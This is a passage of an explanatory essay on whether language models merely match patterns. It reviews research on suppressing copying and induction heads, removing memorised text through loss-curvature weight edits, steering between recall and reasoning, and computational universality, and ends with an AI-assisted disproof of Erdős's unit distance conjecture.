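| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
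| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard test, the two models were about equal overall. When the answer was excluded, HAPAX did significantly better on 26 tasks and significantly worse on two. Both models began to succeed on these tasks at about the same point in training, so suppressing copying didn't delay the ability.

The second test probably overstates HAPAX's ability, however. Its training taught it to avoid tokens that had already followed the current one, and in this test the answers to earlier questions are always wrong for the current question. This is clearest in the sentiment task, which has only two labels. Excluding the right label means that all five examples carry the wrong one, so a model could get every question right by avoiding the label it has seen. In a later run with 2.8 billion weights, HAPAX scored 86.7% on sentiment with the answer excluded but only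 28.8% in the standard test, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This pattern looks more like the result of avoiding labels it has seen than of reading the sentence.

The top two rows of the table are the fairest comparison, because excluding the answer hardly changes them. HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on both. For example, it put 78% of verbs into the past tense, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. Some of this gain may come from not repeating an earlier answer, but avoiding repetition isn't enough to produce the past tense of a new verb. So the model developed this ability even though copying was of little use to it.

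This is good evidence against the training reading for simple in-context tasks. It also explains the sudden improvement of 2022. On the old measure, the ordinary model improved abruptly while HAPAX got worse. When Şahin and colleagues used only tokens that couldn't be copied, the ordinary model no longer improved abruptly, and HAPAX did at least as well.

### What the suppression cost

The HAPAX model predicted ordinary text much worse than the ordinary model did. At 5,000 steps, its loss on new text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 2.70 for the one with random tokens left out. The gap between HAPAX and the ordinary model is about 1.6 bits per token. Most of it comes from text that repeats itself, and HAPAX was slightly better at predicting tokens that couldn't be copied.

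HAPAX also did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt. When asked to pick the first of five listed words, it was right 17% of the time, slightly below chance, while the ordinary model was right 96% of the time. When asked to find a person's name in a news sentence, HAPAX scored 20% and the ordinary model 72%.

The score on the three whole-sentence tasks in the standard test fell sharply, from 39.2% to 9.4%. These tasks ask the model to classify news stories, judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, so it has to pick from a small set of answers it has usually just seen. They are classed as abstractive, but a model that avoids repeating itself is at a severe disadvantage on them. The 2.8-billion-weight version's score on these tasks also fell, from 41.2% to 23.2%, although it did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart across all 34 tasks,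 with 25.2% against 23.0%.

A stricter version of HAPAX offers more support for the scale argument. It also left out tokens that nearly repeated an earlier pair, such as the same word with a space in front of it, which removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss. Random copying fell by 89%, and average accuracy on the standard abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, about half the ordinary model's. But nobody trained a control with 52.5% of its tokens left out at random, so the drop in accuracy could come from the loss of training signal. The drop was also uneven across tasks. The strict version matched the ordinary model at naming capital cities, with 29% right, and was better at translation.

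These models are small, their absolute accuracy is low, and tasks like naming capitals and forming plurals are much simpler than general reasoning. Each condition in the main experiment had only one training run, though two further pairs of runs followed the same trends. A larger model could still need copying to learn something harder.

Copying is difficult to suppress because training tends to produce it in another way as long as it lowers the loss. Şahin and colleagues found this in several earlier attempts. When they penalised the attention pattern typical of induction heads, the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and went on copying. When they reset each induction head to random weights as soon as it formed, a model with 160 million weights formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) similarly reports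 that, in a model of that size, changes to the training data that weakened some induction heads strengthened others.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion weights a built-in component for copying. On a test with 128 random tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied better. The number of induction heads is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a model copies.

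### Switching off induction heads in finished models

Ablation results are much less encouraging. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) switched off induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, the model sees ten short letter strings, each labelled "Foo" if it alternates, like XHXH, or "Bar" if it is random, and must then label a new string.

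Crosbie and Shutova replaced the output of the chosen heads with its average over ordinary text. Researchers often prefer this to setting the output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. As a control, Crosbie and Shutova switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In another test, they left the induction heads on but stopped them from attending to the tokens that the copying rule would pick out. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

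| | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| 1% of heads, random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| 1% of heads, induction | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| 1% of heads, only copying pattern blocked | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| 3% of heads, random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| 3% of heads, induction | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| 3% of heads, only copying pattern blocked | 58.7% | 61.2% |

In Llama, 1% of the heads is about ten out of 1,024. Blocking the copying pattern did nearly as much damage there as removing the heads, and in InternLM it often did more. This is evidence against the shared-weights reading, since the loss seems to come from blocking the copying and not from disrupting unrelated work in the same heads. One exception was a task about pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Llama's accuracy fell from 99% to 69% when the researchers removed 3% of the heads but only to 82%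 when they blocked the pattern, so those heads were probably also helping in some other way.

These results support the run-time reading, but for a narrower ability than the word "abstract" suggests. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing outside the prompt, so the model has to use the examples to find which label goes with a pattern like XHXH. This makes the task extractive by the definition used here, and in the letter tasks the block directly prevented the heads from attending to the labels. A model that could still detect the alternation but could no longer retrieve the labels would fail in the same way.

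The tests on ordinary language suggest the same. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy over having none. When Llama had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, switching off 1% of its heads removed 64% of the improvement if they were induction heads and 12% if they were chosen at random. Switching off induction heads hurt accuracy more with examples than without them, except on a hate-speech task in Llama. The heads seem to matter more for learning from the prompt than for what the model can already do.

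A larger ablation can damage a model more generally. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, ran similar letter tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off one induction head made little difference, but switching off three or more reduced the model's success at recognising strings that did have the pattern by over 75 percentage points. Removing more heads also led to broken output, so it is hard to tell whether the model had lost pattern recognition in particular. Qwen2.5-7B declined more smoothly.

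Doan and colleagues had more success with individual neurons. They identified neurons that become more active when a model gets stuck repeating itself. Deactivating those in the middle layers reduced repetitive output with little loss of accuracy on the letter tasks, whereas deactivating those in the last layers lowered accuracy by up to 60%. So deactivating the right neurons can suppress some repetition in a trained model without removing its ability to learn from examples.

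*From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports the effect of silencing 16 induction heads in Pythia models, a rough test of whether a model would start to reason if its copying were suppressed. In two comparisons, accuracy on combinations already shown to the model fell from 66% to 26% and from 81% to 56%. On new combinations, accuracy rose only from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%. Suppressing copying therefore revealed little ability to combine things in new ways.

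### Copying the words or the meaning

An induction head copies one token at a time, which is awkward for a word of several tokens and no use for translating it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models also have heads that copy whole words or names. In their example, a model splits "waxwing", a kind of bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word comes up again and the model has just written "w", a token-level induction head attends to "ax" and copies it. A concept-level induction head instead attends to the end of the word, where models tend to collect its meaning, and copies the meaning of the whole word.

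To find concept-level heads, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that help predict the token after next. They ran a model on a prompt that contained "waxwing" and recorded each head's output just before the word was due to appear again. They then inserted this output into a run on a prompt where random text had replaced the first "waxwing". If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after the upcoming "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word. They found token-level heads in the same way, using random tokens and measuring the probability of the next one. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped.

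Then they switched off one set of heads at a time and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or translate. Without its token-level heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and supply synonyms and antonyms. Without its concept-level heads, it got worse at those three tasks but could still copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words with either set switched off, because the remaining set was enough. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia were less clear.

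Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token-level heads and asked models to repeat whole passages. Given a sentence about a commentator who catches himself borrowing light from "my poet's fiery orb", Llama-2-7B kept the sense but changed the word order and replaced the orb with "his". Asked to copy a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, Llama-3-8B wrote a one-line equivalent. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". The researchers chose 32 heads because that was enough to show the effect without stopping the copying altogether, so the examples show what can happen but don't measure how often it does.

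These models could still carry over meaning when exact copying was suppressed, which suggests that this ability does not depend on exact copying at run time. Some concept-level heads in one model, OLMo-2-7B, had scored highly for token-level copying earlier in training, which is weak evidence that the two abilities are linked during training. But Şahin and colleagues found that HAPAX models develop concept-level heads about as strong as those in ordinary models. The HAPAX models also develop function-vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples illustrate, and these mattered more for abstractive tasks than the heads with high prefix-matching scores.

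The models may still have been matching patterns. Copying a meaning is still copying, and recognising a task from five examples could plausibly be done by matching a template. The results contradict only the claim that a model loses the larger patterns when it loses the smallest ones.

### Why late removal can hurt more

In the ordinary model of Şahin and colleagues, switching off the top two previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero. The same ablation did less harm in HAPAX, and less still in the stricter version. The researchers infer that when training rewards copying, a model comes to route much of its work through a few tightly connected heads, and that without this reward it spreads the work out.

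*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) measured this difference outside language, in a network that labels positions along simulated genetic sequences. Removing the blocks that let the trained network take in distant parts of the sequence lowered its accuracy by 35 percentage points. A network trained without those blocks from the start was only 4 points less accurate, because it had learned to get most of the same information through its normalisation layers, which mainly keep signals at a steady size.

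*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) notes that ablation can also produce internal states that no input could cause. Later layers have not learned to handle these states, so errors in those layers may account for some of what looks like a lost ability.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, when researchers remove attention heads, heads in a later layer sometimes make up for part of the loss. The drop in performance after an ablation therefore shows how much one finished model, with everything else left unchanged, relied on that component for one task, not how much the ability depends on the component in general.

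The two kinds of experiment therefore don't contradict each other, because a model that learned to answer from examples with copying can fail badly when researchers suppress the copying, even if another model could have learned to do so with very little of it.

None of these experiments tested long chains of reasoning, where exact copying may matter most. A model that solves an equation by restating it after each operation has to copy every number exactly. Paraphrasing did no harm to a sentence about a poet, but changing −132 to −123 would make the solution wrong. Suppressing copying in a trained reasoning model might well ruin its derivations because the model could no longer carry intermediate results forward accurately. This would be a much more ordinary kind of dependence on copying than a fractal one.

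## Removing memorised content from a model

Induction heads copy from the prompt, but models can also repeat text they saw only in training. Given the start of the first chapter heading, Llama 3.1 70B can produce almost the entire first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, according to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*. If a model used the same weights for this recall as for reasoning, removing one would damage the other.

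Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues removed most of the verbatim recall from OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). The model could still do logic about as well as before, but its arithmetic got much worse.

### Sharp and flat directions

Loss curvature measures how quickly a model's loss rises when someone changes its weights. A direction, in this context, is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Training leaves a model near the bottom of a valley in the loss, so a small step of size s in some direction has roughly this effect:

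increase in loss ≈ ½ × h × s²

Here h is the curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 adds 0.01 bits to the loss if h is 2, and 1 bit if h is 200. Directions with high curvature are called sharp, and those with low curvature are called flat.

Earlier studies measured the curvature of the loss on one example at a time and found that memorised examples lie in sharp directions. Even a slight change to the relevant weights can make a model lose an exact passage it has stored, which sharply increases its loss on that passage.

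Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many passages, which reverses the pattern. Suppose one direction affects only a single memorised passage, with a curvature of 200, while another affects every passage, with a curvature of 2. For the memorised passage, the first direction is 100 times sharper. But over a sample of 10,000 passages, its average curvature is 200/10,000, or 0.02, while the second's is still 2, so the first is now 100 times flatter. Different memorised passages depend on different directions, so their sharp curvatures mostly don't accumulate in any one direction, whereas a mechanism that many passages share stays fairly sharp on average.

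### Dropping the flat components

Exact curvature would require a number for every pair of weights, far too many for a language model. Merullo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two sets of statistics for each weight matrix. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded the activity entering each matrix and how strongly the loss depended on what came out. The input statistics give a list of input directions, each with a strength μ, and the output statistics give a list of output directions, each with a strength λ. Every pairing of an output direction with an input direction is one component of the matrix, and its estimated curvature is:

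curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. In a tiny matrix with output strengths of 9 and 1 and input strengths of 8 and 2, the four components have curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2, which total 100. With a share of 60%, only the first component would be kept.

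They used 60% for OLMo-2 7B, and edited two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately. The edit doesn't need a list of memorised passages, though the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

Memorised and ordinary text both use the flatter and the sharper directions, so the components don't divide neatly into recall and everything else. The edit relies on a difference in how strongly each kind of text activates them. At layer 22, memorised text activated the flatter half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly.

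### What the edited model lost

To measure recall, the researchers gave the model 64 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They chose passages that the unedited model almost always completed. They also tested whether the model could supply the last eight tokens of famous historical quotations. The table compares these scores with those from a selection of other tests, all in per cent.

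| Kind of task | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Verbatim recall | Historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Facts from memory | TriviaQA | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Facts from memory | PopQA | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Facts in the prompt | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Facts in the prompt | OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | 88.8 | 89.4 |
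| Arithmetic | School word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Arithmetic | Multi-step sums | 29.2 | 11.6 |
| Logic | True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |
| Logic | Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Logic | Ordering seven objects from clues | 32.8 | 30.4 |

Merullo and colleagues summarise the results as a spectrum. On their main tests, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original accuracy on logic, 93% to 99% on questions with the facts in the prompt, 74% to 86% on questions that required facts from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. It kept only 3% to 16% on verbatim recall.

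The model retained common facts better than rare ones. It was almost as accurate as before at naming a country's largest city, but its accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so average surprisal rose by about a quarter of a bit per token. The model's writing stayed grammatical, but when asked to continue "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, it kept repeating "toil and trouble" instead of going on to the fire and the cauldron. It still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly.

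The edit probably hid some of the memorised text rather than erasing it. When the researchers altered the position of the prompts, the average stretch that the edited model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and expect that further training could bring some of them back.

Curvature also may not be needed to suppress recall. Merullo and colleagues split the matrices with a standard method that uses only the weights, then dropped the smallest components. This reduced recall to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations, nearly the same as the curvature edit. On a smaller model with a billion weights, the curvature edit was clearly better at suppressing recall of the quotations.

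The edited model gained 4.8 points on true-or-false logic expressions, which is 12 more correct answers out of 250 and could be due to chance. In the researchers' example of an improvement, the model evaluates "False or not (True) and False". It groups the expression wrongly and concludes that "False or not (True)" is true when it is false. It still gets the right answer, but only because its grouping ends in "and False", which makes the whole expression false whatever comes before.

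On some other reasoning tests, the unedited model did little better than guessing, so it had little ability to lose. It scored 35% at tracking three objects as people swap them, where guessing gives 33%, and 54% at judging whether an argument is valid, where guessing gives 50%. Tests on which it scored well above chance are better evidence. These include the true-or-false expressions, the ordering puzzles and a test of who is lying (82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after). These results suggest that a model can lose most of its verbatim recall and still do simple logic.

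### Why arithmetic suffers

In one of the word problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model planned the solution correctly, writing exactly the same reasoning as the original, and found 80 and 160. It then added the three numbers to get 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums, or that it may calculate them with precise machinery that only arithmetic uses. Both explanations fit what other researchers have found about how models add, because the rules in a bag of heuristics are narrow patterns and the dial method could give a wrong digit if its angles were slightly off.

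Arithmetic might also be fragile under any damage to the model, since a sum, unlike a true-or-false question, has many wrong answers close to the right one. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method for erasing chosen passages, raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did. Yet the model's score on multi-step sums fell only from 29.2% to 27.2%, and its score on word problems only to 61.0%. This counts against general fragility as the full explanation and suggests that the flat components matter for arithmetic in particular.

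*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that models do not do arithmetic by recalling memorised sums. The study estimated how much each of 5 million training documents contributed to particular answers from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. It relied on influence functions, which use the curvature of the loss to estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document counted slightly more in training. Removing a document and retraining would measure its contribution directly, but would take far too much computation.

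The researchers asked two models 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, or the value of x in an equation. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared among those 500, even when it occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The answers to intermediate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, were usually missing from the 500 too.

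The influential documents for mathematics problems often showed how to solve that type of problem, in words, formulas or code. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that helped with one problem tended to help with others of the same type but with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from such documents instead of retrieving answers. The method could miss some retrieved answers, because when a sum occurs in thousands of documents, no single one might have much influence, and the researchers checked only a sample of the training data. But the results make it less likely that the models looked up each sum.

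A model could do arithmetic by a general procedure that lies in flat directions. The curvature estimate depends on how much a component matters across the sampled text, and most text contains no arithmetic. A component that helped with every addition problem, including new ones, could still look flat because few tokens depend on it. Flatness would then indicate rare use, and memorised passages would be only one example.

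Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found that the sample used to measure curvature does matter, at least in a small image classifier. They gave 10% of its training images wrong labels, which it had to memorise, and then kept only the directions with the highest curvature in a single layer. In a late layer, this separated the memorised labels from the general skill when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images. The separation was weaker when the sample also included the wrongly labelled images.

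Researchers could test arithmetic in a similar way by measuring a language model's curvature on text full of sums before editing the model. If its arithmetic then survived while its recall of unrelated passages still fell, the original damage would have come mostly from the rarity of arithmetic in ordinary text. They could also check whether the edit harms rare sums more than common ones, as it did with facts, which would suggest that the model had memorised sums.

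### Removing other kinds of weights

The idea that removing parts of a model might help it reason predates the curvature edit. In 2023, researchers introduced LASER, which replaces selected weight matrices with simpler approximations, and found that it sometimes raised scores on reasoning tests. Chen, Bruna and Bietti tried to explain why in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024).

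Given "Madrid is located in", the small model Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 50% to "the" and 8% to "Spain". After LASER simplified some of its feed-forward weights, "the" fell to 3% and "Spain" rose to 30%. "In the" is a very common word pair, and the edit had weakened the model's tendency to complete it. The model also got better at completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary" but "the" is also a plausible next word.

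During training, Pythia-1B began to predict "the" in such sentences after about 10 steps, but took about 2,000 steps to prefer the right name. Chen and colleagues found the same order in a two-layer transformer trained to recall a token from its prompt. Half the time, they replaced that token in the training data with a fixed, meaningless one. The feed-forward layer learned the meaningless token early, and the attention layer later learned to find the right one. When they removed the last feed-forward layer, the transformer chose the right token with a probability of about 98%.

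These results count against the scale argument's conclusion for a finished model, because weakening a short-range pattern left the more complex ability in place and even made it easier to see. On harder problems, the benefit depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. With one example, LASER raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-3 on school mathematics from 56.0% to 66.1%, but with eight, the score fell from 82.7% to 82.3%. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B gained about a point with one example and lost two to three points with eight. More examples probably show the model what kind of answer to give, so unwanted associations interfere less.

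Chen and colleagues classify naming the country Madrid is in as reasoning, because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". Merullo and colleagues would classify it as recalling a fact. Two edits can therefore both seem to preserve reasoning while preserving different abilities.

Bernstein and colleagues found a clearer case of memorisation hiding a general ability. They trained a small transformer to infer a numerical rule from examples in its prompt. When training included only a few different rules, the transformer first got better at new rules, then got worse as it memorised the ones it had seen. Removing the flat directions from one of its feed-forward layers restored about half of what it had lost on new rules, but doing the same to the adjacent attention layer made it worse. Bernstein and colleagues also use a simplified mathematical model to show that removing flat directions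 can do harm, because useful but weak features can end up in the same directions as memorised noise. When there is little noise to remove, keeping every direction works best in that model.

Mathematics also seems separable from many other abilities. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activity passing through it. For Llama 3.2 1B, they took the 15% of weights with the highest scores on mathematics problems and left out any also in the top 15% for reading comprehension or general knowledge. The remaining weights made up 1.5% to 1.8% of the model.

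Setting these weights to zero destroyed nearly all of the model's mathematical ability, including on tests the researchers hadn't used to find the weights. Its reading and general knowledge suffered about as much as when they removed the same number of weights at random. When they also zeroed the shared weights, the model lost its other abilities too. Multiplying the selected weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in an 8-billion-weight model, improved scores on school mathematics by 4% to 17% across the five models tested.

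Arithmetic and factual recall both got worse after the curvature edit, but this result suggests that they don't have to fail together. The two edits also caused different kinds of damage. In the researchers' example, Llama could no longer write a coherent solution to a word problem, while OLMo could still plan one after the curvature edit and got only the sum wrong. Christ and colleagues probably removed some weights that help set up a problem as well as some that help calculate the answer.

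### One direction for recall and reasoning

A model's internal activity might also vary along a single direction, with recall at one end and reasoning at the other. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in four families of models. They recorded each model's activity at the end of questions that mainly need reasoning, such as a sum, and questions that mainly need memory, such as the name of a capital city. They then averaged the activity for each kind of question and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. This direction is in the model's activity, whereas the curvature method uses directions in its weights.

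This direction separated most reasoning questions from most memory questions, in both English and Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, the positions of exam questions along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning they required. Programming tasks fell near the middle, which makes sense because programming requires both logic and knowledge of the language.

Hong and colleagues then pushed the models along the direction while the models answered. Pushing towards reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's score on school mathematics from 49.0% to 53.1%, and on exam questions that require reasoning from 24.2% to 33.5%. Mistral 7B's scores rose by about one point. Pushing the other way generally improved scores on memory questions. It also lowered scores on altered mathematics problems more than on the well-known originals, which suggests that the models had partly memorised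 the originals.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, repeated the analysis on a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and checked for simpler explanations. With 200 questions of each kind, matched for length, a single direction sorted them with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier based only on which words the questions contained reached 96%. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different vocabulary, so the direction might mostly reflect subject matter. The steering results are better evidence that the direction affects how a model answers, but they don't show that it represents reasoning in general.

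Nabi also compared the model with a version that other developers had trained further on mathematics using rewards. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. Its cosine with the original direction averaged only 0.45 across the layers (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). So even if one direction controls the balance between recall and reasoning, it can change with further training.

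These results concern a model's activity as it answers different questions. Two kinds of question can produce different activity while relying on many of the same weights, so deleting memorised content might also affect reasoning, even when a single direction cleanly separates the two kinds of activity.

### A core without the facts

In an interview that Goodfire quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that AI agents are poor at going beyond what exists on the internet and might be better with less knowledge. He wants to find ways to remove some of that knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". Bernstein and colleagues similarly aim for what they call "intelligent yet ignorant" models.

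The curvature edit partly supports this idea. After the edit removed much of a model's factual knowledge, the model could still do simple logic, and it could answer most trivia questions when the relevant page was in the prompt. A small core might therefore look up facts and use a calculator for arithmetic.

But the edit didn't make the model reason better overall. On a set of 27 difficult tasks, its average score fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. Most of the loss came from multi-step sums and counting objects, but the average on the other 25 tasks also fell by about one point. Karpathy's suggestion that less knowledge would improve a model has not been tested on anything like an agent working on an unfamiliar problem.

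One objection is that reasoning needs facts to work on. In one example, Hong and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times that of another wave. The model reasoned that the wavelength would be a quarter as long, so the wave would travel a quarter as fast. After they steered it towards recall, it stated that the speed of sound in air doesn't depend on frequency, and gave the right answer.

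Looking things up doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model that doesn't know a fact exists may not realise it should search for it. A model also couldn't search usefully without knowing what ordinary words mean. The proposal is more plausible if the core keeps common facts and loses only rare ones, such as the names of chief executives. The curvature edit happened to do roughly that. Deciding which facts to remove is harder, because a doctor's reasoning depends on many facts that are rare in ordinary text. On exam questions about health, the edited model's score fell from 34.5% to 30.1%.

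All the edits to language models described here also act after training, so they can show only what a finished model still relies on. If the scale argument is about training, a model might need to memorise a great deal before it can learn to reason, even if it can later lose most of those memories. The curvature edit doesn't test the role of small patterns either, such as common word pairs and basic grammar. It mainly removes long, specific passages. Nearly all text uses the small patterns, so they probably lie in the sharp directions, which the edit keeps.

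Researchers would have to train a model from scratch to find out whether a cognitive core can develop without the facts. They could, for example, use text that demonstrates many procedures but contains few rare facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that high-quality examples of procedures might be more useful for reasoning than trying to cover every case. Their evidence comes from a few simple kinds of mathematics, and they found no proof that learning one procedure helps with a different one.

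## Whether a pattern matcher can be generally intelligent

A critic who has shown that language models only match patterns still needs the second premise of the limiting argument, that pattern matching can't yield general reasoning. If that premise is true and general intelligence requires general reasoning, no pattern matcher can be generally intelligent. The premise is plausible for a table of word pairs but much less obvious for a system that has learned templates and procedures. Whether such a system can be generally intelligent depends partly on what "generally intelligent" means.

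### Breadth and efficiency

People often use "general intelligence" to mean competence at a wide range of tasks. On this definition, how a system acquired that competence doesn't matter.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. If two students get the same mark in Spanish, one after six months of lessons and the other after ten years, they are equally competent, but the first learned far more efficiently.

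If general intelligence means breadth, a system that only matches patterns could have it, because with enough patterns it would be competent at nearly everything people ask of it. If general intelligence means efficiency, the number of patterns matters little compared with how much experience the system needed to learn them and how well it handles tasks they don't cover. According to the 2024 post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, Chollet believed that language models only seem to reason because they have seen so many problems to match against. The efficiency definition makes it more plausible that a pattern matcher can't be generally intelligent, but doesn't prove it, since a system that works by patterns might still learn new ones quickly.

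Neither definition should require perfection. The same post points out that people aren't fully general reasoners either, since hardly anyone could play seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in their head.

### Computing with eight patterns

Picture a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. To get the next row, look at each cell together with its two neighbours, and find its new value in this table:

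| Cell and neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton that updates a row of 0s and 1s only by matching patterns of three digits. For example, the row 00010 becomes 00110, which becomes 01110. Yet the mathematician Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row to serve as the program.

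So the premise is false as a claim about what is possible in principle. A system that matches only small patterns can perform any computation if it writes down and rereads each result and has unlimited space and time. A language model with a reasoning trace does write and reread its results. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proved that transformers can compute much more when they can write many intermediate steps. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) showed that a prompt could get an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to correctly apply each of 2,027 text-rewriting rules that together can run any program.

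But this kind of universality is common, and even spreadsheet software has it. The first result shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and in the second, people supplied the rules. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* concludes only that nobody can rule out general reasoning in language models. Finding out whether training produces it requires looking at what trained models have done.

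### What was new in the unit distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. A point in a large grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65, such as those 8 steps across and 1 up, or 4 across and 7 up. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances 1, which gives nearly 8n pairs.

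This works because 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes factor further in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There, 5 is (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 is (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Picking one factor from each pair gives different points at the same distance from the origin:

- (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
- (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours. But the primes get larger (17, 29, 37 and so on), so the distance grows and the grid has to grow with it. The total is about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The c/log log n term shrinks towards 0 as n increases, and Erdős conjectured that this was essentially the best possible.

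In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to The Decoder, Sawin describes this gain as about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

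*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by nine mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account of what was new. The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, called number fields, in which one ordinary prime can split into many pairs of factors. In the simplified version, the prime 101 splits into f pairs, and f grows as the number fields get larger. The number of ways to pick factors grows exponentially with f, without requiring larger primes. Each number in such a field corresponds to a list of f complex coordinates, and the proof keeps only one, which puts all the points back in the plane.

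The points spread out as the fields grow, and some choices of factors don't correspond to an actual number. Both problems stay manageable in certain infinite towers of number fields.
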